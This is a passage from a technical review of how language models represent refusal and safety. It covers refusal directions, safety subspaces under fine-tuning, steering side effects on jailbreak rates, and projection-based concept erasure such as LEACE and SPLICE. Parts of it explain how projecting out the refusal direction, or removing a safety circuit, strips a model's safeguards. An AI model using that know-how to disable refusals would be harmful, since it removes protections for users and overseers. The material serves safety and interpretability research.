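Centring moves the zero point without changing the refusal direction. Suppose safe images have an average reading of 5 along the direction, unsafe images 6 and coloured images 5.5. Subtracting 5.5 gives −0.5 for safe images and 0.5 for unsafe ones, so the gap is still 1 but the sign now distinguishes the two groups. Centring also matters for deletion, because removing the whole reading of 5 or 6 would strip out a component that every image shares. Removing only the deviation from 5.5 preserves that component.

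### One direction or several

A mean difference yields only one direction, even if the model uses several. To find more, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests disguised in various ways, then fitted a linear map W from its activations before this training to those afterwards. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. The singular value decomposition of W − I separates the change into orthogonal directions, ordered from the largest change to the smallest.

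One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and several smaller ones responded to the form of the request. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts. Intervening on a third changed refusals for one family of disguised requests but not for the others. In the first ten layers, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change when the model learned from example answers. The number of directions needed to account for the change peaked around layer 20.

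The decomposition always makes these directions orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the model's own features are orthogonal. The method also detects only what the extra training changed. Pan and colleagues note that it may miss features the model already had, such as recognition of toxic content.

An ordinary refusal probe may also combine several safety directions, since components that predicted refusal about as well as the probe had cosines near zero with it. For this explanation to hold, the probe must combine a great many directions. The sum of k orthogonal vectors of equal length has a cosine of 1/√k with each, so cosines of 0.1 would require 100 directions. The near-zero cosines could equally mean that the probe relies on information the training never altered.

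Joad and colleagues tested how stable a refusal direction is. They computed a reference direction from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it answered, then recomputed it 100 times from random samples of 32 prompts of each kind. The cosine similarity with the reference averaged 0.96 and was never below 0.90 (a summary table in the paper puts the average at 0.92). But a direction computed by contrasting harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the reference.

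Both contrasts compare refusals with answers, but only the first also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. The near orthogonality suggests that the stable "refusal direction" largely represents the harmfulness of the request. Joad and colleagues likewise conclude that it is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, not a general axis of refusal. Resampling cannot reveal that harmfulness is mixed with refusal, because the two are mixed in every sample.

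The comparison of eleven categories of refusal also needs careful interpretation, because ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. Any peculiarity of that pool entered all ten and probably made them look more alike than they are. Strengthening any of the eleven had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, both when it should and when it should not. The directions differed mainly in how they changed the wording of refusals, such as whether the model cited its own limitations or the harm involved. One direction may therefore be enough to monitor whether a model is inclined to refuse, but identifying the reason requires several.

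The number of directions also depends on how a model learned to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. Training examples of refusals often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", and each example pushes the activation towards producing the first word. If that word is always the same, the pushes are nearly parallel. Labunets measured their spread with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when every row lies along one line. The stable rank for refusals in OLMo-2 was between about 1 and 3. Fine-tuning on more varied openings raised it and made refusal depend less on any single vector.

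This result comes from one small model, but it is a reason to expect that models trained on different refusals will need different numbers of directions. Researchers should therefore measure the number for each model rather than reuse one from another. If they find several safety directions, they still need separate tests to establish that those directions form a subspace used only for safety.

### When to stop

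More examples reduce sampling error. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when one set of examples is fixed and the other is a random sample of size N, the total variance of the mean difference is proportional to 1/N. Quadrupling N therefore halves the typical error. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of 0.96 with 32 prompts of each kind. If sampling error alone keeps it below 1, 128 of each should give about 0.99. When they used up to 128 prompts, their steering results changed by at most four percentage points.

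A steering direction can be unreliable for reasons other than sampling error. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied mean-difference steering of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When they do not, a larger sample makes their average more precise but does not make the differences more alike. Braun also compared seven types of prompt and found that they gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, although these steered the model about equally well.

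To decide when a sample is large enough, a researcher can first set aside test prompts that differ from the training prompts in topic and genre, as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) does with 50 prompts. The researcher then estimates the direction from two separate samples of the same size and doubles that size until the two estimates have a cosine of at least 0.95. If the estimates differ only because of sampling error, each is within about 13 degrees of the direction that unlimited data would give. The threshold is a judgement call, and an edit close to something important may need a stricter one.

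Bootstrap resampling gives a range for any statistic, such as the cosine between the estimated direction and a suspected contaminant. It draws many samples of the original size from the data, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic for each one. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) uses the central 95 per cent of these values as the range. When many prompts come from one template, the bootstrap should draw whole templates rather than individual prompts, because near-copies make an estimate look more certain than it is.

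Next, the researcher estimates the direction again using data from a different source. D'Incà and colleagues use the cosine between training and validation directions as one criterion for choosing a layer. Joad and colleagues found that the average cosine fell from 0.96 to 0.70 when the reference direction came from XSTest, a separate collection of prompts. That reference used 161 refused and 194 answered prompts, so sampling error probably explains little of the drop. When separate samples agree with each other but not with outside data, adding more prompts of the same kind will not help, and the researcher needs to change the contrast.

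If the direction passes the earlier tests, the last test is to intervene on it using the held-out prompts, with random directions as a control. A second direction is worth adding only if it recurs across samples and improves the held-out result by more than a random direction does. Comparisons across samples should use whole subspaces, because two components of similar size can mix differently in each sample while still spanning the same plane. The search ends at the first additional direction that fails, because removing a direction also removes part of the features that overlap it.

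## Testing whether safety can be separated from capability

A direction can be a poor target for editing even if it accurately predicts harmfulness and controls whether a model refuses. If the model also uses that direction for mathematics or for following instructions, deleting it will damage those abilities too.

A direction is decodable if a linear readout along it predicts the property, and exclusive if nothing else the model needs depends on it. Suppose a harmful request adds 2 to the reading along some direction, and the difficulty of any mathematics in the prompt adds between 0 and 1. Harmful requests will have readings between 2 and 3 and harmless ones between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly. But deleting the direction also removes the information it carries about mathematical difficulty.

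Such sharing is likely. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) points out that a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it for being harmful. The model needs the same understanding to answer harmless requests.

### Projecting fine-tuning updates

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. Several proposed defences are based on the assumption that safety occupies a small subspace of the weights that later training could leave unchanged. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive negative result, from a study of five open models: Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-2 7B.

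Ponkshe and colleagues looked for this subspace in the weight changes that made each model safer. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of its aligned version to get the alignment update. They also fine-tuned the base models on only the safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled for harm, to get a narrower safety update. A singular value decomposition then ranks directions by how much each weight matrix changed along them. If the columns of U are the top k directions, P = UUᵀ projects onto the candidate subspace.

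The team then fine-tuned the safer models again, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful question–answer pairs. For each resulting update Δ, the energy-kept ratio is the share that lies inside the candidate subspace:

energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should hold more of the harmful update than of the mathematical one. For comparison, the team built subspaces from randomly chosen singular vectors of the same alignment or safety update, and from the singular vectors of a random matrix.

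The ratio rose in proportion to the number of directions for both updates and all three kinds of subspace, so it showed no such difference. The effects on behaviour did differ. The table below gives results for the aligned models when only a quarter of the directions remained in the update. Accuracy is the share of GSM8K problems solved after mathematical training. Harm is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to answers to harmful prompts after harmful training.

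| Model | Accuracy, before → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm, before → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
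| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In the smallest Qwen model, the top directions produced 43 per cent of the full gain in accuracy and 46 per cent of the full rise in harm. Random directions produced 21 and 20 per cent. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply those along which any update has a large effect, whether useful or harmful.

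The two 7B models fit this account less well. In Llama-2 7B, the top directions produced 36 per cent of the rise in harm, compared with 10 per cent for random directions, but 40 per cent of the gain in accuracy, compared with 30 per cent for random ones. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the top directions produced more harm than random ones and no gain in accuracy. The accuracy gains are small and rounded to two decimals, so the accuracy percentages are rough. Still, the alignment directions in larger models may be somewhat more relevant to harm than to mathematics.

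### Trying to filter out the harm

A more realistic experiment used data that was 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful examples. This time the team removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, leaving Δ − PΔ. Harmfulness and accuracy both fell as the team removed more directions, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if the harm were concentrated in that subspace. For a similar reduction in harm, removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

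The accompanying table lists scores by the share of directions kept. In Llama-2 7B, the full contaminated update raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harm from 1.74 to 3.08. Keeping only the top half of the directions gave scores of 0.25 and 2.15, which is half the accuracy gain with less than a third of the added harm. This is better than the proportional trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues describe. But keeping a random half did just as well, with 0.26 and 2.09, so the improvement came from weakening the update rather than from knowing the alignment directions.

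The team also ruled out some simpler explanations. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, and the models refused only about 3 to 6 per cent of harmless prompts. Projecting one layer at a time did not separate safety from learning either. Results were similar for a model safety-trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

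### Comparing whole subspaces

Perhaps safety has its own subspace somewhere outside the top alignment directions. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared pairs of updates using mode subspace overlap. For each matrix, they took the fewest singular directions that hold a chosen share η of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ directions for two matrices, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

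This overlap score is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other. For random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d, so random subspaces of 100 and 200 dimensions in a 4,000-dimensional space would average 0.05.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful updates was never the largest, even though both kinds of training affect safety, in opposite ways. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. Both came from short training runs on the same aligned model, which may partly explain their similarity. However, with the safety-tuned models instead, the largest overlap was between the mathematical and safety updates, which did not share a starting point.

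The last experiment compared the models' activations on 5,000 prompts each from mathematics problems, BeaverTails, and ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. The team recorded the activation at the last generated token in every layer. Activations for BeaverTails and ToxiGen, which were meant to represent harmful content, did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics, so the team found no distinct safety subspace in the activations either.

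This activation test could easily miss a single useful direction. Suppose activations have three entries. In both sets of prompts, the first two entries share 99 per cent of the energy equally. The third is always +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, so its sign separates the sets perfectly. At η = 0.95, both subspaces are the plane of the first two entries, and at η = 1, both are the whole space, so the overlap is 1 in each case.

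In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B with about 98 per cent accuracy. This shows that harmfulness can be decoded from these models, but not that any direction represents only harmfulness.

Looking only at dominant subspaces may also miss the relevant directions. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found that in 13 of 17 models, directions for word-level concepts lay closer to the low-variance end of the space than matched random directions did. This evidence is only suggestive, because they measured variance across the vectors a model uses to turn activations into words, and their concepts did not include safety.

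### Reconciling the result with single-direction edits

Ponkshe and colleagues consider their findings compatible with successful steering. One direction can strongly control refusal in a given model on a given kind of prompt. They dispute that a model has a stable, low-dimensional subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training. A targeted edit needs only a direction, fitted to a named contrast, that can be removed without the model losing particular other things.

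Refusal seems to meet this weaker condition in at least one respect. Joad and colleagues found that deleting the safety-refusal direction left many other refusals in place, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern.

Whether a search finds a safety subspace may also depend on how the subspace is estimated. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, estimating a safety subspace directly from activations leaves an error that cannot be eliminated, while estimating it from sparse autoencoder features can make the error arbitrarily small. If those assumptions hold, a direct search could miss a safety subspace that exists. One assumption is that the autoencoder isolates individual concepts, which real autoencoders do imperfectly.

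Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, and measured how this changed the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). For one type of jailbreak, the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in this side effect in five models, but 2 per cent in the smallest, Qwen 3B. Removing the refusal component from the steering vectors reduced the average side effect by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model.

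Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got better results by learning which direction to remove. They optimised one direction so that subtracting it from the steering vector restored refusals, while limiting changes to the vector's intended effect and to how often the model refused harmless prompts. The table shows average jailbreak success rates.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal component removed | Learned direction removed |
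|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The unwanted part of a steering vector can therefore be separable even when the standard refusal direction fails to isolate it. This finding concerns the vectors added to a model and gives little evidence about how the model itself stores safety. In both Qwen models, the correction did more than remove the damage from steering, since jailbreaks succeeded less often with the corrected vectors than without steering.

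### What remains in conflict

Some defences based on linear directions work during fine-tuning, the setting in which Ponkshe and colleagues expected them to fail. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent. When they repeated the training with a penalty on movement along one direction, fitted to the contrast between refusing and complying, the share was 11.3 per cent. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 33.3 per cent before training, 35.7 per cent after training without the penalty, and 31.3 per cent after training with it.

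The 3B model was harder to protect. Penalising seven layers did not restore safety because the movement persisted in other layers, so the team had to extend the penalty to fourteen. Reasoning training caused this kind of damage only in the 3B and 7B Qwen models, not in the 14B version or the two models from other families.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a defence that uses a null-space constraint to keep fine-tuning from changing the model's activations on harmful prompts. Removing the constraint raised the harmfulness score from 3.6 to 52 per cent, but raised accuracy on the new task only from 28 to 28.6 per cent. Both defences use activations from harmful prompts, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues took their subspaces from the largest weight changes. This difference probably matters, but confirming this would require testing both kinds of subspace on the same model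 and data.

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network are responsible for safety. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports a sparse circuit whose removal raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent while largely preserving general ability. But *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* finds that safety regions identified from different datasets do not converge. Both findings could be right if refusal depends on many small sets of connections and removing any one of them breaks it.

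Fitting directions to named contrasts also does not guarantee that an edit affects only its target. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-dimensional subspace to each of five categories of refusal, such as copyright and deception. They measured how each edit changed the refusal margin, the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. In Llama-3-8B, deleting one category's subspace changed the margin by an average of 4.06 for that category and 3.71 for the others. Deleting random subspaces changed it by 0.013. All five categories involve the same decision to refuse or comply, and the deleted subspaces included the part of the representation they share for that decision, so this result is not evidence of damage to unrelated abilities.

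### A test to run before editing

Before changing anything, a practitioner can compare the target direction with a set of protected directions. These should cover the capabilities users need and any other safety behaviours that must survive. Each should come from a matched contrast, at the same layer and token position as the target. The layer matters because the similarity between two directions can change with depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that the whitened cosine between their reasoning and safety directions was 0.26 in the first layer and −0.75 in the second-to-last.

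The ordinary cosine comes first. Its square is the share of the protected feature's reading that plain deletion would remove. Next comes the cosine after whitening. For directions a and b, and activations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

cos_w(a, b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √( (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)(bᵀΣ⁻¹b) )

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same idea to the vectors that produce output words, on the theory that independent concepts should be nearly orthogonal after whitening.

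Suppose a = (3, 1) and b = (3, −1), and the activations have variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The ordinary cosine is 0.8, but the whitened cosine is 0. Plain deletion of a would remove 64 per cent of the reading of b. An edit that takes the covariance into account could instead replace x with

x′ = x − a (aᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

which removes a completely and leaves b unchanged. A high ordinary cosine with a low whitened one is therefore a reason to change the method of deletion. If both are high, neither method will spare the protected feature.

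Estimating the whitened cosine reliably requires many activations. Zhu and colleagues estimated Σ from 600 prompts in spaces of 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, so their estimate can have nonzero variance in at most 599 directions. They added 0.001 to the diagonal to make the matrix invertible, and in every remaining direction that constant alone determines the result. It is safer to use several times as many activations as dimensions and to check that the cosine hardly changes when the constant does.

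Both cosines also need a comparison with random directions, although an overlap clearly greater than chance can still be too small to matter. In 4,096 dimensions, the ordinary cosine between random directions is typically about 0.016 in size. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.087 between the safety-refusal direction and a direction for recognising unanswerable questions. In 4,096 dimensions, this would be more than five times the typical random value, yet deleting one direction would remove only 0.8 per cent of the reading of the other.

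For the whitened cosine, the practitioner should apply the same formula to perhaps a thousand random directions, because whitening can widen the range of values expected by chance. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels within the target's contrast and re-estimate the direction, since directions estimated from shuffled labels follow the natural variation of the activations more closely than purely random ones.

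Passing the test justifies only a trial edit on held-out prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, while some with low overlap had strong effects. The effects also depended on how closely the deleted subspace aligned with the model's final decision. If the target lies close to that decision, the trial should cover every behaviour on the protected list, including those whose cosines looked safe.

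## Removing a direction by projection

Deleting a target direction by orthogonal projection also weakens every feature that overlaps it. An oblique projection can preserve a chosen feature, but only by enlarging some activations. This enlargement grows without limit as the preserved feature's direction approaches the target.

### In activations and in weights

Let v be the target direction, with length 1. Subtracting a vector d from the activation x brings the reading along v to zero only if v · d = v · x. Any part of d at right angles to v makes the change larger without affecting that reading. The smallest possible change is therefore d = (v · x)v, which gives the orthogonal projection

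x′ = x − (v · x)v = (I − vvᵀ)x

Here I is the identity matrix. The edit never makes an activation longer, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

Engineers can build the same edit into the weights. If a layer's output is Wz + k, where z is its input and k a list of biases, projecting the output gives

(I − vvᵀ)(Wz + k) = W′z + k′, with W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W and k′ = (I − vvᵀ)k

For a single layer, the two forms agree exactly as long as the edit covers the biases too.

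A language model adds the output of each block to a running total, called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input. For the weight edit and the activation edit to agree across the whole model, the weight edit must cover everything that adds to this total: the token embeddings, any position embeddings, and the output matrices and biases of every attention and feed-forward block. The activation edit must remove the component along the same v after each of these additions. The total then starts with no component along v, and no later block adds one.

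The two edits differ when applied to only part of the network. Editing one matrix removes only what that matrix contributes along v. Projecting the activation at one layer removes what all earlier layers contributed, but later layers can add a component along v again. In models that rescale each entry of a block's output before adding it to the total, the projection has to come after the rescaling, which can reintroduce a component along v. For example, if v is (1, 1)/√2, an output of (1, −1) has no component along v, but doubling its first entry gives (2, −1), which does.

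With the refusal direction as v, the same operation removes a safeguard.

### What happens to neighbouring directions

Let u be another direction of length 1, which the edit ought to preserve, and let ρ be its cosine with v. The projection turns u into u − ρv, whose squared length is

1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

Projecting out a target direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of another feature direction's squared length, where ρ is the cosine between the two. This fraction is 0.99 at a cosine of 0.1, 0.91 at 0.3, 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9. For the refusal categories that Joad and colleagues compared, it would typically be 0.64 to 0.84. The sign of ρ makes no difference, so the projection also removes a feature that points directly opposite the target.

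An oblique projection also subtracts a multiple of v, but uses a different vector, w, to measure how much to subtract:

x′ = x − (w · x)v

To remove v completely, w · v must equal 1. To leave u unchanged, w · u must equal 0. The shortest vector that satisfies both conditions is

w = (v − ρu) / (1 − ρ²)

In the earlier example, with feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8), deleting A and keeping B requires w = (1, −0.75), the vector used to read A without interference from B. The edit turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.75x₂, x₂). This leaves B's direction at (0.6, 0.8), but the activation (0, 1) becomes (0.75, 1), which increases its length from 1 to 1.25.

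No linear edit can avoid this stretching. Let s be the direction of length 1 that is at right angles to v in the plane of u and v, so that u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s. The edit sends v to zero and leaves u alone, so √(1 − ρ²) times the edited s must equal u. The edited s therefore has length

(1 − ρ²)^(−1/2)

which is the smallest possible value for the edit's greatest amplification. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove this bound and show that an edit can attain it.

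| Cosine between target and retained direction | Squared length left by orthogonal projection | Least amplification that keeps the direction intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.09 |

At moderate cosines, preserving a neighbouring direction has little side effect. At a cosine of 0.99, the edit magnifies any noise or unrelated feature along s by a factor of seven. An engineer can limit the amplification to a factor K, but an edit that still removes v completely must then change u by at least 1 − K√(1 − ρ²) of its length. With a cosine of 0.9 and a limit of 1.5, the minimum change is 35 per cent.

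When two features have identical or exactly opposite directions, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other. Samanta and colleagues tested this in 30 small networks that compressed 16 features into four dimensions and gave features A and B opposite directions. They measured detection of B by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Deleting B's direction reduced the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.499 but also raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

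### Linear guardedness

These formulas take the directions as given and do not define when a concept has been removed. Let z be 1 when an input has the concept and 0 otherwise. The activations x linearly guard z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor a + b · x has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

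*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept or, equivalently, when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept label z.

If the average activation is the same for every class, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. This is because replacing each activation with its class average cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss, and when the averages are equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time. If the averages differ, a small weight along their difference will improve on the best constant guess.

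The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both classes have a mean of zero, so class membership is linearly guarded, yet a threshold at zero classifies two thirds of the values correctly. Nonlinear classifiers may also recover a concept that is linearly guarded after an edit.

For a concept present in a share p of the inputs, the covariance between activation and concept is

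c = Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The covariance vector c points in the same direction as the difference in means. An edit of the form x′ = Px + b changes the covariance to Pc, so it guards the concept exactly when Pc = 0. Orthogonal deletion of the difference-in-means direction therefore achieves linear guardedness on the data used to fit that direction.

Deleting a probe's weight vector usually does not remove all the information a linear classifier can use to detect a concept, because the average representations of the classes can still differ along other directions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, deletes its direction and repeats. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase parts of speech from BERT, an early language model, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and a classifier could still detect some of the information, whereas their own method removed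 17 dimensions.

### LEACE

The condition Pc = 0 determines which direction disappears but leaves open what happens to everything else. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to minimise the average squared change, E‖x′ − x‖². For a single yes-or-no concept, the solution is

x′ = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Apart from the centring on μ, this is the covariance-based deletion that spares a feature whose whitened cosine with the target is zero.

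For a concept with several classes, c becomes a matrix C with one column per class. Let H = Σ^(−1/2) be the whitening matrix and Π the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of HC. Then

P = I − H⁻¹ΠH

LEACE whitens the activations, removes the concept with an orthogonal projection, and then reverses the whitening. If some directions have no variance, it uses pseudoinverses instead of inverses. The overall projection is usually oblique in the original space.

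An oblique edit can be smaller than an orthogonal one because the entries of an activation are correlated. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the first entry x₁ and the label z are independent, and each is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The second entry is their sum, x₂ = x₁ + z, so only x₂ is correlated with z. Orthogonal deletion sets x₂ to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, a mean squared change of 1.

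The difference also matters in language models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every block of several models. They fitted each layer's edit after applying the edits to earlier layers, because every edit changes what later layers receive. They measured the models' text prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Model | No edit | Random directions deleted | LEACE | Orthogonal deletion |
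|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Using only orthogonal deletion would have made these models seem to depend on parts of speech much more than they do. In LLaMA 7B, the apparent damage from orthogonal deletion was about two and a half times as large as with LEACE. The orthogonal version also lacked LEACE's centring, so the choice of projection may not explain the whole gap.

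LEACE is less stable than orthogonal deletion because an oblique projection can lengthen an activation. In early tests, activations in some models grew so large at certain layers that the outputs were no longer valid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending the two projections whenever the edit would increase the total variance. Any blend still guards the concept because both matrices map c to zero.

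Minimising the average change does not protect any particular feature. In Samanta and colleagues' networks with opposite features, LEACE raised the error on A to 0.044, almost as much as plain deletion did.

### SPLICE and a worked example

When researchers can name what they want to keep, they can add it as a constraint. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced a method called SPLICE, later renamed SPLINCE, that does this. Let y be a label for a task the model should still perform, and t = Cov(x, y). SPLICE makes the smallest average change that satisfies

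Pc = 0 and Pt = t

For one concept and one task, the solution is

x′ = x − c · qᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (qᵀΣ⁻¹c), where q = c − t · (cᵀΣ⁻¹t) / (tᵀΣ⁻¹t)

The general form is

P = H⁻¹V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀH

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the space orthogonal to the whitened concept covariance. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the whitened task covariance and all directions orthogonal to both whitened covariances. No solution exists if the concept and task covariances are parallel.

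Take activations with two entries, an average of zero and the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

Suppose the concept covariance points along (1, 0) and the task covariance along (1, 1). All three methods subtract a multiple of (1, 0), so they change only the first entry, x₁. Orthogonal deletion subtracts x₁ from that entry, LEACE subtracts x₁ − 0.5x₂, and SPLICE subtracts x₁ − x₂.

| Edit | Result | Mean squared change | Task covariance (1, 1) becomes |
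|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | (0, x₂) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | 0.75 | (0.5, 1) |
| SPLICE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | (1, 1) |

The mean squared changes follow from Σ. For LEACE, the average of (x₁ − 0.5x₂)² is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. For SPLICE, the average of (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. LEACE makes the smallest change but reduces the task covariance, while SPLICE preserves it and changes the activations as much as orthogonal deletion does.

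With one concept and one task, SPLICE's mean squared change equals LEACE's divided by 1 − ρ_w², where ρ_w is the whitened cosine between c and t. In the example, ρ_w is 0.5 and LEACE's change is 0.75, so SPLICE's is 0.75/0.75 = 1. If ρ_w is zero, the two methods are identical. If ρ_w is 0.9, SPLICE's mean squared change is more than five times LEACE's.

SPLICE preserves the whole covariance vector. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only its length would generally be a weaker condition. In the example, the edit (0, √2 x₂) would change the task covariance from (1, 1) to (0, √2), which has the same length but a different direction. A later layer that reads along (1, 1) would receive only 71 per cent of the original covariance.

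### When the choice of projection stops mattering

All three results in the table depend only on x₂, so a classifier trained on any of them has the same information and can compensate for the different scaling through its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove the general case. If two projections delete the same directions, an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. A linear classifier refitted without regularisation then makes identical predictions after either projection, provided its training loss has a unique minimum.

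The choice of projection matters if the rest of the model stays fixed, because its weights were trained on the original arrangement of the representation. It also matters if the refitting penalises large weights, because some arrangements need larger weights than others. Edits to a language model usually leave later layers fixed, so the choice affects the result.

Refitting can also bring back behaviour that the edit was meant to remove. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession from them. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. After they refitted the classifier, accuracy recovered to 78.1 per cent but the gap widened to 0.158. Linear guardedness does not rule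 this out, because it makes the average representations for men and women equal across all biographies, but not within each profession.

A projection that removes a concept cannot fully preserve a task whose label is correlated with that concept. Any linear prediction made from guarded activations has zero covariance with the concept label z, so if the task label y has correlation r with z, the squared correlation between the prediction and y is at most 1 − r². For two balanced labels that agree 90 per cent of the time, r is 0.8, and a linear predictor can explain at most 36 per cent of the variation in y. As with a contaminated direction, the remedy is to balance the examples before fitting the edit.

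### How well SPLICE preserves behaviour

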